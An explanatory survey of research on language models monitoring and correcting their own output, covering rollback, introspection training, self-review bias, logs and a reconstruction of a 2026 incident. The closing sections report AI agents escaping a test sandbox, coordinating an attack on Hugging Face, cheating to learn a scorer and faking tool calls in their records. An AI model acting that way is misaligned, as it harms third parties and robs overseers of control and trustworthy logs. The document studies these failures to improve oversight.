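| Full controller | 56.2% | 4,519 |
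| Same alarms, fixed rollback of 1,024 tokens | 56.8% | 4,552 |
| Rollback with no other change | 54.0% | 4,629 |
| Rollback with a repetition penalty only | 52.2% | 4,743 |
| Five full attempts and a vote | 70.0% | 21,868 |

Rollback alone didn't help, perhaps because the model tends to take the same path again. The elaborate method of choosing where to restart did no better than going back a fixed distance. Making five full attempts helped far more than any controller, but used almost five times as many tokens.

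The small gain also disappeared on a harder set of problems, Omni-MATH. Accuracy went from 16.67% to 16.60%, with two wrong answers corrected and three correct answers made wrong. The researchers suggest that the model may have lacked the ability to solve these problems, in which case a better-timed second attempt would rarely help. They haven't tested this explanation.

### A second stream of the same model

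In all three systems, software outside the network makes the decision. In another design, the model writes two texts at once and can draw on each while writing the other. It could then write the biography in one stream and comment on it in the other, and the comments would reach the first stream as words.

*Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) runs several copies of a model, called workers, on the same problem with a shared key-value cache. Each worker reads the others' cached keys and values as if they were part of its own earlier text. The software adjusts the position information so that each worker's own text comes last in its context. When one worker writes a token, the others can use it immediately without reprocessing it.

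*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) points out that reading several blocks of cache is mathematically equivalent to reading one ordinary cache with the same tokens, if the network had encoded those blocks in sequence. Sharing a cache therefore doesn't give a worker secret access to the others' computations. The benefit of sharing is speed. With a 32-billion-parameter model and a cache of about 4,000 tokens, a pass for two workers took only 9% longer than a pass for one.

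Rodionov and colleagues found that a worker with access to another's text often continued its own without taking into account that the other had found a mistake or already solved the problem. They therefore inserted a question every thousand tokens, asking a random worker whether its work was redundant. The workers could often, but not always, identify the redundancy and change course. The researchers measured accuracy and how well the workers collaborated, but not how often one worker caught another's errors.

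*Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a monitor. It splits a reasoning model into a private thinking stream and a public writing stream, which share a cache and can draw on each other's text as it appears. At the end of each paragraph of thinking, or after 20 tokens if that comes first, the software inserts a question into the thinking stream about whether the thoughts are sufficient for the next part of the reply. If the model gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the software pauses the writing. It then hides the question from the model to avoid disturbing the reasoning.

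This question is about whether the thinking is far enough ahead, not whether the reply is correct. But Yakushev and colleagues also tested the design on safety, where the model considered the risks of a request in its thinking stream while already writing the reply. This is the closest any of these designs comes to a test of one stream monitoring another.

Simultaneous streams were already familiar from speech models. At each time step, Moshi (2024) combines the user's speech, its own speech and a stream of text into one input. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text by training models to produce a token in every output stream on each pass. A stream can read everything the others produced at earlier steps, but not what they produce at the same step.

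This sets a minimum delay for a monitoring stream. If the writer produces "6" at step 10, the monitoring stream can first react at step 11, while the writer is producing its next token. The writer can read that reaction at step 12. So a one-word warning could arrive after one more token, though a useful explanation would take longer.

Su and colleagues present extra streams as a way to give an outside monitor more to read, not to check and correct the reply. They found that these streams could reveal a model's awareness of its situation when neither its reply nor its main reasoning mentioned it.

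None of these three projects was designed to measure how often one stream catches another's factual mistakes. A second stream would have the same weights as the writer, so it would probably make the same ones unless it could look things up.

### Revising words already in place

Diffusion language models don't need rollback because they don't write strictly from left to right. Zhang and colleagues describe how these models start from a wholly or partly masked sequence, fill in many positions at once, and refine the result over several passes. A related family of models edits a draft by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. In both cases, a word can depend on words that come after it.

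In the Lovelace biography, for example, a later pass could use her date of death and her age at death to correct 1816 to 1815 without changing the sentences in between.

Some diffusion models can't make this change. In the simplest form of masked generation, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in. To revise it, the software has to mask it again, which is called remasking, and needs a way to choose which tokens to remask. It could pick those with the lowest probability, but that criterion has the same weakness as other uncertainty signals.

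The ability to revise text is a form of control and doesn't by itself provide monitoring. A model that refines every position on every pass may correct an error without any signal that the error was there. Researchers could measure how well it corrects errors by planting wrong tokens in a draft and counting how many it replaces and how many correct tokens it spoils. Revision also makes it harder to show text as the model writes it, since a user who has already read "1816" may not notice when it changes.

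## Can a model be trained to report its own states?

The controllers in the previous section read the writing model's probabilities or activations from outside and usually did not pass their findings back to it. Developers could instead try to train the model to report such signals itself.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to report its own states. In the first stage, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Later stages favour replies that people or programs rate highly. The activations matter only for the output they produce, and no training example pairs them with a correct description. The training text contains many reports of inner states, but people wrote them about themselves, so a model can learn from them how such a report sounds but not whether it is true of its own network.

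A model can gain some ability to report its own states as a side effect of other training. This happened when Macar and colleagues trained a model to favour the better of two replies.

### Ratings without special training

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether models could rate their own states without training for the task. They generated 40 conversations of ten turns each and, after every turn, asked the model to rate how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9. They asked similar questions about interest, focus and impulsivity. Each question went to a separate copy of the conversation, so the model's context never included its earlier ratings. For comparison, they trained a probe for each of the four states.

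The digit the model favoured hardly changed from turn to turn, so they calculated an expected rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

E = Σ i · P(i)

If a model assigns a probability of 60% to "7" and 40% to "8", its most likely answer is 7, but its expected rating is 7.4. In Llama-3.2-3B, expected ratings correlated at 0.40 to 0.76 with probe readings from before the question. Martorell and Bianchi concluded that self-reports could track a model's states through a conversation.

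*Don't Ask*, a revised version of the paper, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Asking the question changed the probe readings, and the ratings mostly matched the state after the question, not the one before it. William James described a similar problem in people, whose feelings change when they name them. The earlier state was still available through the key-value cache, but there was no strong evidence that the model used it.

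The ratings weren't specific either. A rating was often more strongly associated with the probe for a different state than with the probe for its own state. The ratings were also associated with the model's rating of the user (0.27 to 0.38) almost as strongly as with its rating of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44). Models with up to 27 billion parameters did no better at tracking the state before the question.

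Steering the activations moved the ratings in the expected direction, so the ratings have some internal cause. But the probes may measure the emotion that the text expresses. Their later readings also come from the same pass that produces the rating, so they may partly reflect the rating itself.

### States that software can check

Geiping avoids emotions by asking about recorded events, such as which expert, or sub-network, processed a token. He calls the ability to report them proprioception, after the human sense of where one's limbs are, and sets three criteria:

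- The state is real and checkable. An observer with access to all the model's computations can verify it, and reporting it neither creates nor changes it.
- The state is internal. Nobody can read it directly from the text, though someone might infer it with enough computation.
- The report follows natural changes in the state, even if the visible text stays the same.

He wrote 12 types of question in three groups. The first group is about routing, such as which expert ranked highest for the token "cat" in layer 17. The second is about the next-token probabilities at "cat", including their entropy. The third is about the results of applying the logit lens to intermediate layers, including the decision depth, the earliest layer from which the model's top prediction stayed the same.

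All these questions concern a token already in the conversation, so the report comes after the state. That delay helps with the first criterion, because later tokens can't change what the network computed at "cat". The model is recalling an earlier state, as in Mill's account of introspection, rather than observing a current one.

One of the questions would be directly useful in the Lovelace biography. It asks for the model's strongest prediction at a given token, other than the token that followed. If the model sampled "6" after "181" by bad luck, the right answer at "181" would be "5". But the network can't look this up, because later positions can't read the last layer's output. It has to recover the answer from lower layers or work it out again from the text.

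### Training on a state that keeps changing

Training changes the weights, which also changes the states the model has to report. Suppose a developer records that expert 5 ranks highest for "cat", but after further training expert 12 does. The label "5" is then out of date. The model can still learn to answer "5" by associating it with the word "cat", but this teaches it to ignore its current state.

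Geiping therefore never stores labels. In the first training stage, the software adds a question and a template answer to an ordinary prompt, runs the network, and uses the correct expert from that same pass as the training target. In the second stage, the model writes its own reply to a prompt and then answers a question about the conversation in its own words. The software runs the whole conversation through the network, reads off the correct answer and trains the model on it.

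He also made guessing from the token alone less rewarding. The software kept a lookup table of the most common answer for each combination of token, layer and question. When the correct answer matched the table, the example counted only a tenth as much in training.

These precautions had a measurable effect. The correct answers to most kinds of question changed considerably during training, and where they changed, the trained models mostly gave the current answer.

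Outdated targets may be less harmful for other kinds of self-report. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour they were meant to describe. This happened only while the targets stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour, and the explanations were about behaviour, not internal states.

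### How accurate the reports were

Geiping's main results come from LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small open model with 32 experts in most layers. The table shows its accuracy after both stages, with a separate version of the model for each group of questions.

| Question about an earlier token | Blind guess | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
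| What share of the routing weight did that expert get? | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| What was the top prediction, apart from the token that followed? | Below 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| What probability did the token that followed have? | 1.0% | 26.3% | 36.1% |
| What was the entropy? | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| What was the decision depth? | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

The lookup table is a better baseline than a blind guess. For decision depth, the model was ten times as accurate as guessing but barely better than the table. A version trained on all 12 types of question scored 34.2%, less than the table did. The routing results are much stronger. A version trained only to name the top expert was right 70.5% of the time, and 62.5% of the time when the table would have been wrong.

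Even these results don't rule out that the model infers its answers from the text, because the table uses only the token, not the words around it. A stricter comparison would be with a separate network trained to predict the same answers from the whole conversation, without access to the model's activations.

Models with 256 experts per layer, where a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time, also learned to report their routing, and Geiping describes their reports as "somewhat" accurate. Model families differed greatly in how well they could report the routing in their own earlier replies, as opposed to the user's messages. Accuracy on its own replies is the relevant measure for a model monitoring its own writing.

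### Does the report follow the state?

The routing skill carried over to conversations with different numbers of turns and to words at different places in a message. The model could also answer questions about the routing used for one of its earlier answers about routing.

The third criterion requires a harder test, in which the state changes but the text doesn't. Geiping created one using near-ties between experts, where small rounding differences can change which expert ranks first, depending on whether the software processes one conversation or several at once. The model accurately named one of the two nearly tied experts, but when the ranking differed between the two ways of running the software, it could only guess which expert had come first. The reports therefore reflect the router's approximate ranking, but not the exact outcome of a close decision.

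He also forced the network to use different experts. The models that had completed both stages still reported the routing better than chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one. The above-chance results are evidence that the reports depend on the state. The exception matters because a random replacement is the hardest to guess from the text.

### What the training changed

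The version trained on all 12 question types kept most of its other abilities. Its score fell from 83.9% to 82.9% on school maths and from 90.4% to 89.3% on following instructions, but from 87.8% to 79.8% on MATH-500. Some other models lost more. Qwen3.6, for example, fell from 87.3% to 57.6% on school maths after the first stage of training on the probability questions. Geiping attributes such losses to poorly tuned training settings.

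The models' behaviour changed little. They claimed fewer human attributes, such as having a body, and may have become slightly more aware of being evaluated. Honesty and harmful behaviour stayed broadly the same.

The skill also didn't clearly extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. On trivia questions, the version trained on all 12 types became slightly worse at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.72). Training on the probability questions made the model more likely to report an injected concept, but no better at detecting one. Before training, it never reported one. Afterward, it did so in 20.6% of trials with an injection and 34.9% of trials without one.

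### Training a model to detect steering

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models directly on injected vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. In half of the training examples, the software injected a concept and the model had to name it. The rest taught the model when not to report one, and included examples with no injection or with random noise.

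Before training, the models detected at most 8.1% of injections. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% and correctly named 71.2%, while the weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. No model gave a false positive in the main test, but Gemma 2 9B did in 4 to 6% of trials in a separate test of where the injection occurred.

Rivera and Africa expected detection to depend on how large the disturbance is relative to normal variation in the activations:

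SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here α is the strength of the injection, v is the concept vector, and Σ describes how activations normally vary across prompts. At a given strength, a vector is easier to detect if it points in a direction in which activations normally vary little. The formula implies that detection improves sharply above a certain strength. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

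The skill extended to new concepts, but only to some new kinds of vector. Researchers can calculate a concept vector in several ways, and the results may point in different directions. Gemma detected 89 to 96% of vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as its training vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more). When the similarity was below 0.3, it detected at most 9%, even though the vectors were just as large. The training may have contributed to this, because it taught the model to ignore random noise. A detector this specific would probably miss an ordinary factual error unless the error disturbed the activations in a similar direction.

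Detection also didn't help the models resist steering. When Rivera and Africa steered models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers more often than the originals. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer. The training also sharply reduced the models' abilities. Gemma's score on school maths fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and a weaker version of the same change kept the full detection rate but brought the score back up to only 33.2%.

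In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained Llama models to identify which of ten sentences contains an injected concept, a task where chance is 10%. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, improved from 9.6% to 60.6% accuracy, averaged over injection layers and strengths. The 8-billion-parameter model improved less, from 16.8% to 28.3%. Choosing the injection layer at random during training was important, since the smallest model reached only 28.2% with a fixed layer.

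They also report that the skill transferred to an untrained task, in which the model had to identify which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The smallest model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, where chance is 50%. Always picking the same sentence would also score 50%, so the original model, at 30.2%, tended to pick the weaker injection. Training removed this tendency but left the average close to chance. The trained model did score 100% at its best combination of layer and strength, so it may have the skill under some conditions.

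Every training example contained an injection, and the reply always began by saying that the model had detected one. The model could therefore learn to locate a disturbance without learning to recognise when there was none. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether the skill extends to states that arise naturally, such as internal conflict over an ambiguous prompt.

### Moving recognition closer to the error

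Even a perfect report about a past token may come too late to help with the text. *From Confession to Inhibition*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, proposes training a model to recognise its mistakes earlier and earlier, in five stages:

1. The model finishes its reply and then reports any mistakes in a separate turn.
2. It reviews the reply and corrects it before the turn ends.
3. It interrupts itself while a mistake is under way.
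4. It hesitates before making the mistake, for example by expressing uncertainty or looking something up.
5. It avoids the mistake with no visible hesitation.

The first stage is the same as the confession training in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*. Each later stage uses models from earlier stages to find mistakes and build new training examples. Every valid correction earns a reward, and earlier corrections earn slightly more.

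The main measure is correction latency, the number of tokens between the start of a mistake and the model's first valid response to it:

latency = position of the response − position where the mistake begins

If the model writes "1816" and corrects it 40 tokens after the "6", the latency is 40. If it writes "or rather" immediately after the "6", the latency is 1. If it hesitates before the digit, the latency is negative. The average can mislead if it leaves out mistakes the model never corrects. A model that fixes one mistake in ten within two tokens would then seem better than one that fixes nine in ten within 20. The post also calls for the full distribution of latencies and the rate of false interruptions on correct answers.

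The proposed first experiment uses a database of fictional people and places. The model receives an incomplete or misleading record and a question about it, so a program can identify exactly where an unsupported claim begins. Researchers would then compare an untrained model with models trained through the first, second and third stages.

The falsification test is meant to distinguish whether the model recognizes mistakes earlier or has learned a habit of interrupting at likely moments. Researchers would train probes to detect mistakes from activations on complete replies, then apply them to partial replies. If training makes the model interrupt earlier but the probes don't detect mistakes any earlier, that would be evidence of a timing habit, according to the post.

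This test could count a real success as a failure. Obeso and colleagues' probes could detect made-up details in ordinary models as they wrote, so the information may already be there before training. If training taught the model to use that information, the model would interrupt earlier, but the probes might not improve.

The post is a proposal and reports no results. As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a study that runs the curriculum. The closest related work is probably a project, described on OpenAI's alignment blog, that trains agents to give a visible signal when they misbehave.

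There is also some evidence against the idea that recognition leads to prevention. Rivera and Africa's models learned to recognise steering and became easier to steer. But their training didn't reward resistance, whereas the later stages of the curriculum would reward prevention directly. The second and third stages would also rely partly on synthetic corrections. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, synthetic corrections made Llama-3.1-8B restart more often but not more successfully.

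### Monitoring or only the appearance of it

The main risk is that a model learns to imitate self-monitoring. It might interrupt itself, express doubt and announce a check because doing so earns rewards, whether or not it has detected anything.

Suppose a justified interruption earns 1 point, an unjustified one costs c points, and a share p of the training answers contain a mistake. A model that interrupts every answer earns, on average,

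p − (1 − p)c

points per answer, while a model that never interrupts earns nothing. If half of the answers contain mistakes, interrupting all of them pays whenever c is below 1. If one in ten does, it pays only when c is below about 0.11. So if the penalty is too small, a model that can't yet recognise mistakes does better by always interrupting.

Testing the model on correct answers that closely resemble the faulty ones would expose this habit. Researchers should also vary where the mistake occurs. If the model detects mistakes, its interruptions should move with them, but if it has learned a routine, they will tend to stay at the same points.

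A model could pass both tests just by rereading its own text. That would still be useful monitoring, but it wouldn't show that the model can report its internal states. Geiping's forced-routing test and a comparison with a separate model that is given only the text could help show this ability. Martorell and Bianchi's comparison with ratings of the user is another useful control, because a model's reports about its own state shouldn't be nearly interchangeable with its reports about the user's.

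To test whether recognizing a mistake causes the model to correct it, researchers could suppress the internal signal that appears to trigger an interruption and check whether the model still makes the correction. If it does, announcing the mistake may have played no part in correcting it.

*From Confession to Inhibition* suggests asking the model afterwards whether each interruption was justified or only a ritual, and using its answers for further training. But a model can learn to give these answers as a ritual too, so researchers would still need to check them against mistakes they had planted themselves.

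## What do later review and logs show that live watching does not?

A live monitor has to judge the Lovelace biography before the model has finished it. A reviewer who waits has the whole text and can compare the year of birth with the age at death given several sentences later. The reviewer also has time to search the web or use a slower method, but by then the error is already in the text.

Late checking takes three forms. The model can review its own finished answer, another model or a person can review it, or software can keep a log for someone to investigate later.

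### The model as its own reviewer

OpenAI's confession training, which Joglekar and colleagues introduced in December 2025, teaches a model to finish its answer and then report its mistakes in a separate turn. In this kind of training, the reward for an honest report has to be separate from the reward for the answer. Otherwise, if admitting a mistake lowers the answer's reward, the model is rewarded more for not reporting mistakes. Even with separate rewards, a model can report only the mistakes it recognises, and models seem to judge their own work less well when it appears in the conversation as their own.

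*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models. In one experiment, a model wrote patches for real software problems and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. They varied only where the patch appeared when the model rated it: in a new conversation as part of the user's message, in the model's own previous turn, or in the same reply as the rating.

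In a new conversation, the model's ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when it was in the same reply. Given a random working patch and a random failing one, the model would rank them wrongly about 1 time in 100 in the new conversation and 11 times in 100 in the same reply. The drop came mostly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches when the model had just written them.

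Some effects on safety judgements were larger. The researchers used comments hidden in the code to lead models to write insecure patches, then asked whether each patch should go into the project. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

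In a new conversation, telling the model who had written a patch usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The patch's position in the conversation had a much larger effect, mainly when the model had actually written the patch. With patches from another model, the AUROC for the previous-turn format stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model on a fixed set of other people's work could therefore miss the problem.

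A model that reviews its previous turn can read the keys and values cached when it wrote the patch, while a model in a new conversation has to process the patch again in a different context. The model with the original cache did worse, so access to its earlier states didn't improve the review. This doesn't prove that the cached states caused the bias, because the position and role of the text also changed.

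Khullar and colleagues count confessions among the methods that present the text as the model's own, so confessions might suffer from the same bias. Training a model specifically to confess could reduce the bias, but they didn't test this. Giving models more room to reason before rating didn't consistently help. Their tasks were also fairly simple, so it's uncertain how large the bias would be in long sessions of real work.

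### The same error from someone else

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it knows the answer and doesn't use it. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in a prefill at the start of the model's reply. In Tsui's example, the error was answering "The answer is 3" when asked what 1 + 1 is. The model corrected the error in the user's message but not in its own reply.

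Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after the same error in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy, 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that developers hadn't trained to reason at length, on tasks ranging from trivial sums to multi-step maths. The blind spot was smaller in two closed models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

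This comparison changes both the speaker's role and the position in the conversation, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two. A user's message ends before the model starts a new turn, which is a natural place to disagree, while a prefill leaves the model in the middle of its own answer. The test is therefore closer to correction during writing than to review of a finished answer, although Khullar and colleagues found a related weakness in actual reviews.

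The planted errors also make the potential gain look larger than it is for real ones. Tsui collected maths and factual errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as a user's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest. This result is a reason for caution about the near-perfect ratings in Khullar and colleagues' new conversations, where the model had to judge and score a patch. A fresh start doesn't guarantee that a model will find its errors, especially if it has no better information than before, as with a wrong year learned in training.

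Tsui traces much of the blind spot to training examples. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, a typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections of data from reasoning models, the median is 30 to 170 such words per example. Training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced it by 89.3%, which would lower a blind spot of 64.5% to about 7%.

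He also looked for a cause inside two small models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. He averaged the activations at the last token of errors in the model's reply, then subtracted the same average for errors in the user's message. Steering the models along the difference made them correct more of their own errors. The word "Wait" worked through a largely separate mechanism, so the way a model represents who is speaking is only part of the explanation.

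In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued that models struggled to correct their own reasoning. In Tsui's summary, models give poor feedback on their own work when nobody supplies the right answers. Many developers have since trained models on long written reasoning that includes corrections, and the model that Kou and colleagues tested wrote "wait" after most planted arithmetic errors. So at least some models can now correct their reasoning without help. But Khullar and colleagues found the bias they studied in reasoning models too, so training a model to look for errors hasn't made it an impartial judge of its own work.

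### What a separate reviewer gains and loses

The simplest separate reviewer is the same model in a new conversation. This removes the effect of having just written the text but keeps everything the model learned in training, including any wrong dates. A different model may have learned the right date, but it may also have learned the wrong one from the same web page. A person with a reference work, or a program that can search one, can check the date without relying on what either model learned.

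A second reviewer is less useful the more its mistakes overlap with the first's. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both, but if they always miss the same errors, the figure stays at 20%. Two models from the same developer may share more misses than two from different developers. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Spiliopoulou and colleagues in which models favoured text from related models as well as their own. This bias doesn't show that related models miss the same errors, but it is a reason to measure the overlap before relying on a related reviewer.

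A separate reviewer doesn't have the writer's cached states unless someone provides them. If the reviewer is a copy of the writing model, it can use the cache directly and avoid processing the text again. A reviewer with different weights has to work from the text or from a summary such as a probe's score, because the cached keys and values work only in the network that produced them.

How much this loss matters depends on the error. Obeso and colleagues' probes found made-up details almost as well when another model read the text, so the writer's states added little for that task. A reviewer who needs to know what the writer considered and rejected may lose more, because that information might appear only in hidden reasoning or in the activations. Giving the reviewer the hidden reasoning would help, but it would also expose the reviewer to the writer's justification for what it did.

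Asking for a review as a follow-up question in the same conversation is easy and saves computation, because the reviewer can share the writer's cache. But Khullar and colleagues warn that this probably makes the monitoring worse. They recommend copying the record into a new conversation and asking for the judgement there. The reviewer then has to process the whole record again, which takes little computation for a short biography but a lot for the record of an agent that has worked for days.

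### What a log contains

A log of a model's work usually contains the prompt, the text the model wrote, any tool calls and their results, and some timestamps. It may also include hidden reasoning and the probabilities of the chosen tokens. It rarely includes the activations or the full list of token probabilities at each step.

Storage explains much of this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream after each of the 32 layers contains 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, saving these activations takes about 262 kilobytes per token, or 262 megabytes for a 1,000-token biography. The biography's tokens take about 2 kilobytes, because 17 bits can identify any token in the model's vocabulary. Saving a full list of next-token probabilities for each position would take about as much space as saving the activations.

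Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow for automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support the provider's monitoring after the system goes on sale and the monitoring of the system in use. The general duty doesn't specify that logs include activations or token probabilities.

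This duty has not started yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety rules, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists a start date of 2 August 2028. A chatbot that writes biographies would not normally be a high-risk system, so the duty wouldn't apply to the Lovelace example.

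### Recovering the activations later

If a log omits the activations, an investigator can recover them by running the saved text through the network, because the same tokens and weights produce the same states. The network processes the logged tokens instead of sampling new ones, so the investigator can't end up with a different biography.

Replaying the text up to "181" gives the probabilities of "5" and "6", even if nobody saved them at the time. An investigator with the weights could find out whether the sampler made an unlucky draw or the model gave the wrong year a higher probability. They could also run a probe that nobody had built when the model wrote the biography, or use a method that is too slow for live monitoring. A probe can have the same information during a replay as it would live, but the replay's result comes too late to change the original text.

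Unlike an ordinary transcript, the log must include the actual tokens, because software can split the same visible text in more than one way. It must also include everything in the context, including hidden instructions, markers, reasoning and tool results. The investigator also needs the exact version of the weights, because running the log through an updated model would produce the activations of a different network.

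Some interventions leave gaps that a replay can't fill unless the software recorded them separately:

- After a rollback, the final text doesn't contain the deleted tokens, so a replay of that text misses the abandoned attempt.
- If software steered the activations, running the same tokens without the vector gives the unsteered states.
- SRGen's correction changes the probabilities of one token and then disappears, so a replay gives the probabilities from before the correction.
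- The temperature affects the draw but not the activations, so its value has to be in the log.

Even with a complete record, rounding can make the numbers in a replay differ slightly from the originals, as it did for the nearly tied experts in Geiping's test. A probe score of 0.501 during writing might become 0.499 in a replay, which changes the verdict if the threshold is 0.5. Most conclusions shouldn't depend on differences this small, but an investigator who wants to know exactly why an alarm went off needs the original score.

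### Six weeks from an attack to a reconstruction

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how long an investigation can take. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when its agents got out of their isolated test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. All but the last of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

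| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test run doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to shut down a compromised internal service |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
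| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert about unusual activity, with no known connection to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' involvement |
| 26 August | METR publishes its reconstruction |

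OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended by comparing its records with Hugging Face's findings. The same account and other details appeared in both investigations. A live monitor at either company would have had only its own company's part of this evidence.

Missing evidence was only part of the cause of the delay. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack. The staff who investigated it traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using an improvised message board. They could have acted on this, but they let the run continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet appreciate how significant the communication between agents was. In Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring had worked at least partly, but control had not.

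### What the records revealed

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

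Someone reading one of these transcripts live would have seen an agent exchanging messages with others, but not how the group was organised. METR later traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, and found that one agent coordinated much of the work. While it was active, this agent sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board. The researchers picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received tasks from it, directly or through other agents.

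The transcripts also show agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task and then joining it. A model can therefore describe what is wrong with its conduct without changing it. The agents were recognising a broken rule, not introspecting, but here too the information was present and did not control their behaviour.

OpenAI looked for the origins of the behaviour by reviewing the logged reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of earlier runs. It found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the incident. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. No single conversation could have revealed such a trend, and a monitor that counted only the total would have missed it.

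The two investigations give different accounts of the agents' motives. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Both accounts could be right about different agents, but METR's is more specific, and METR reached it by tracing how the attack grew out of discussions on the board.

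### How far to trust a log

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity. To measure how much, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

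How the records are selected also affects what they can show. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection helps find attackers but can't show what proportion of agents attacked, because it leaves out many that didn't. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board.

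Some agents also interfered with their own records. METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the record showed something other than what the agent had done. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, and it found no successful deletion of earlier records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different records, but in either case a log is better evidence if the agent can't tamper with the software that writes it.

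The transcripts were also hard to review because many were millions of tokens long. METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and these agents made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description, and the reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent check the review, it suggested that the review might have been too harsh.

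The review was not very independent, because GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators, though it found no specific case of lying. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but they say an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time they had without the AI reviewers.

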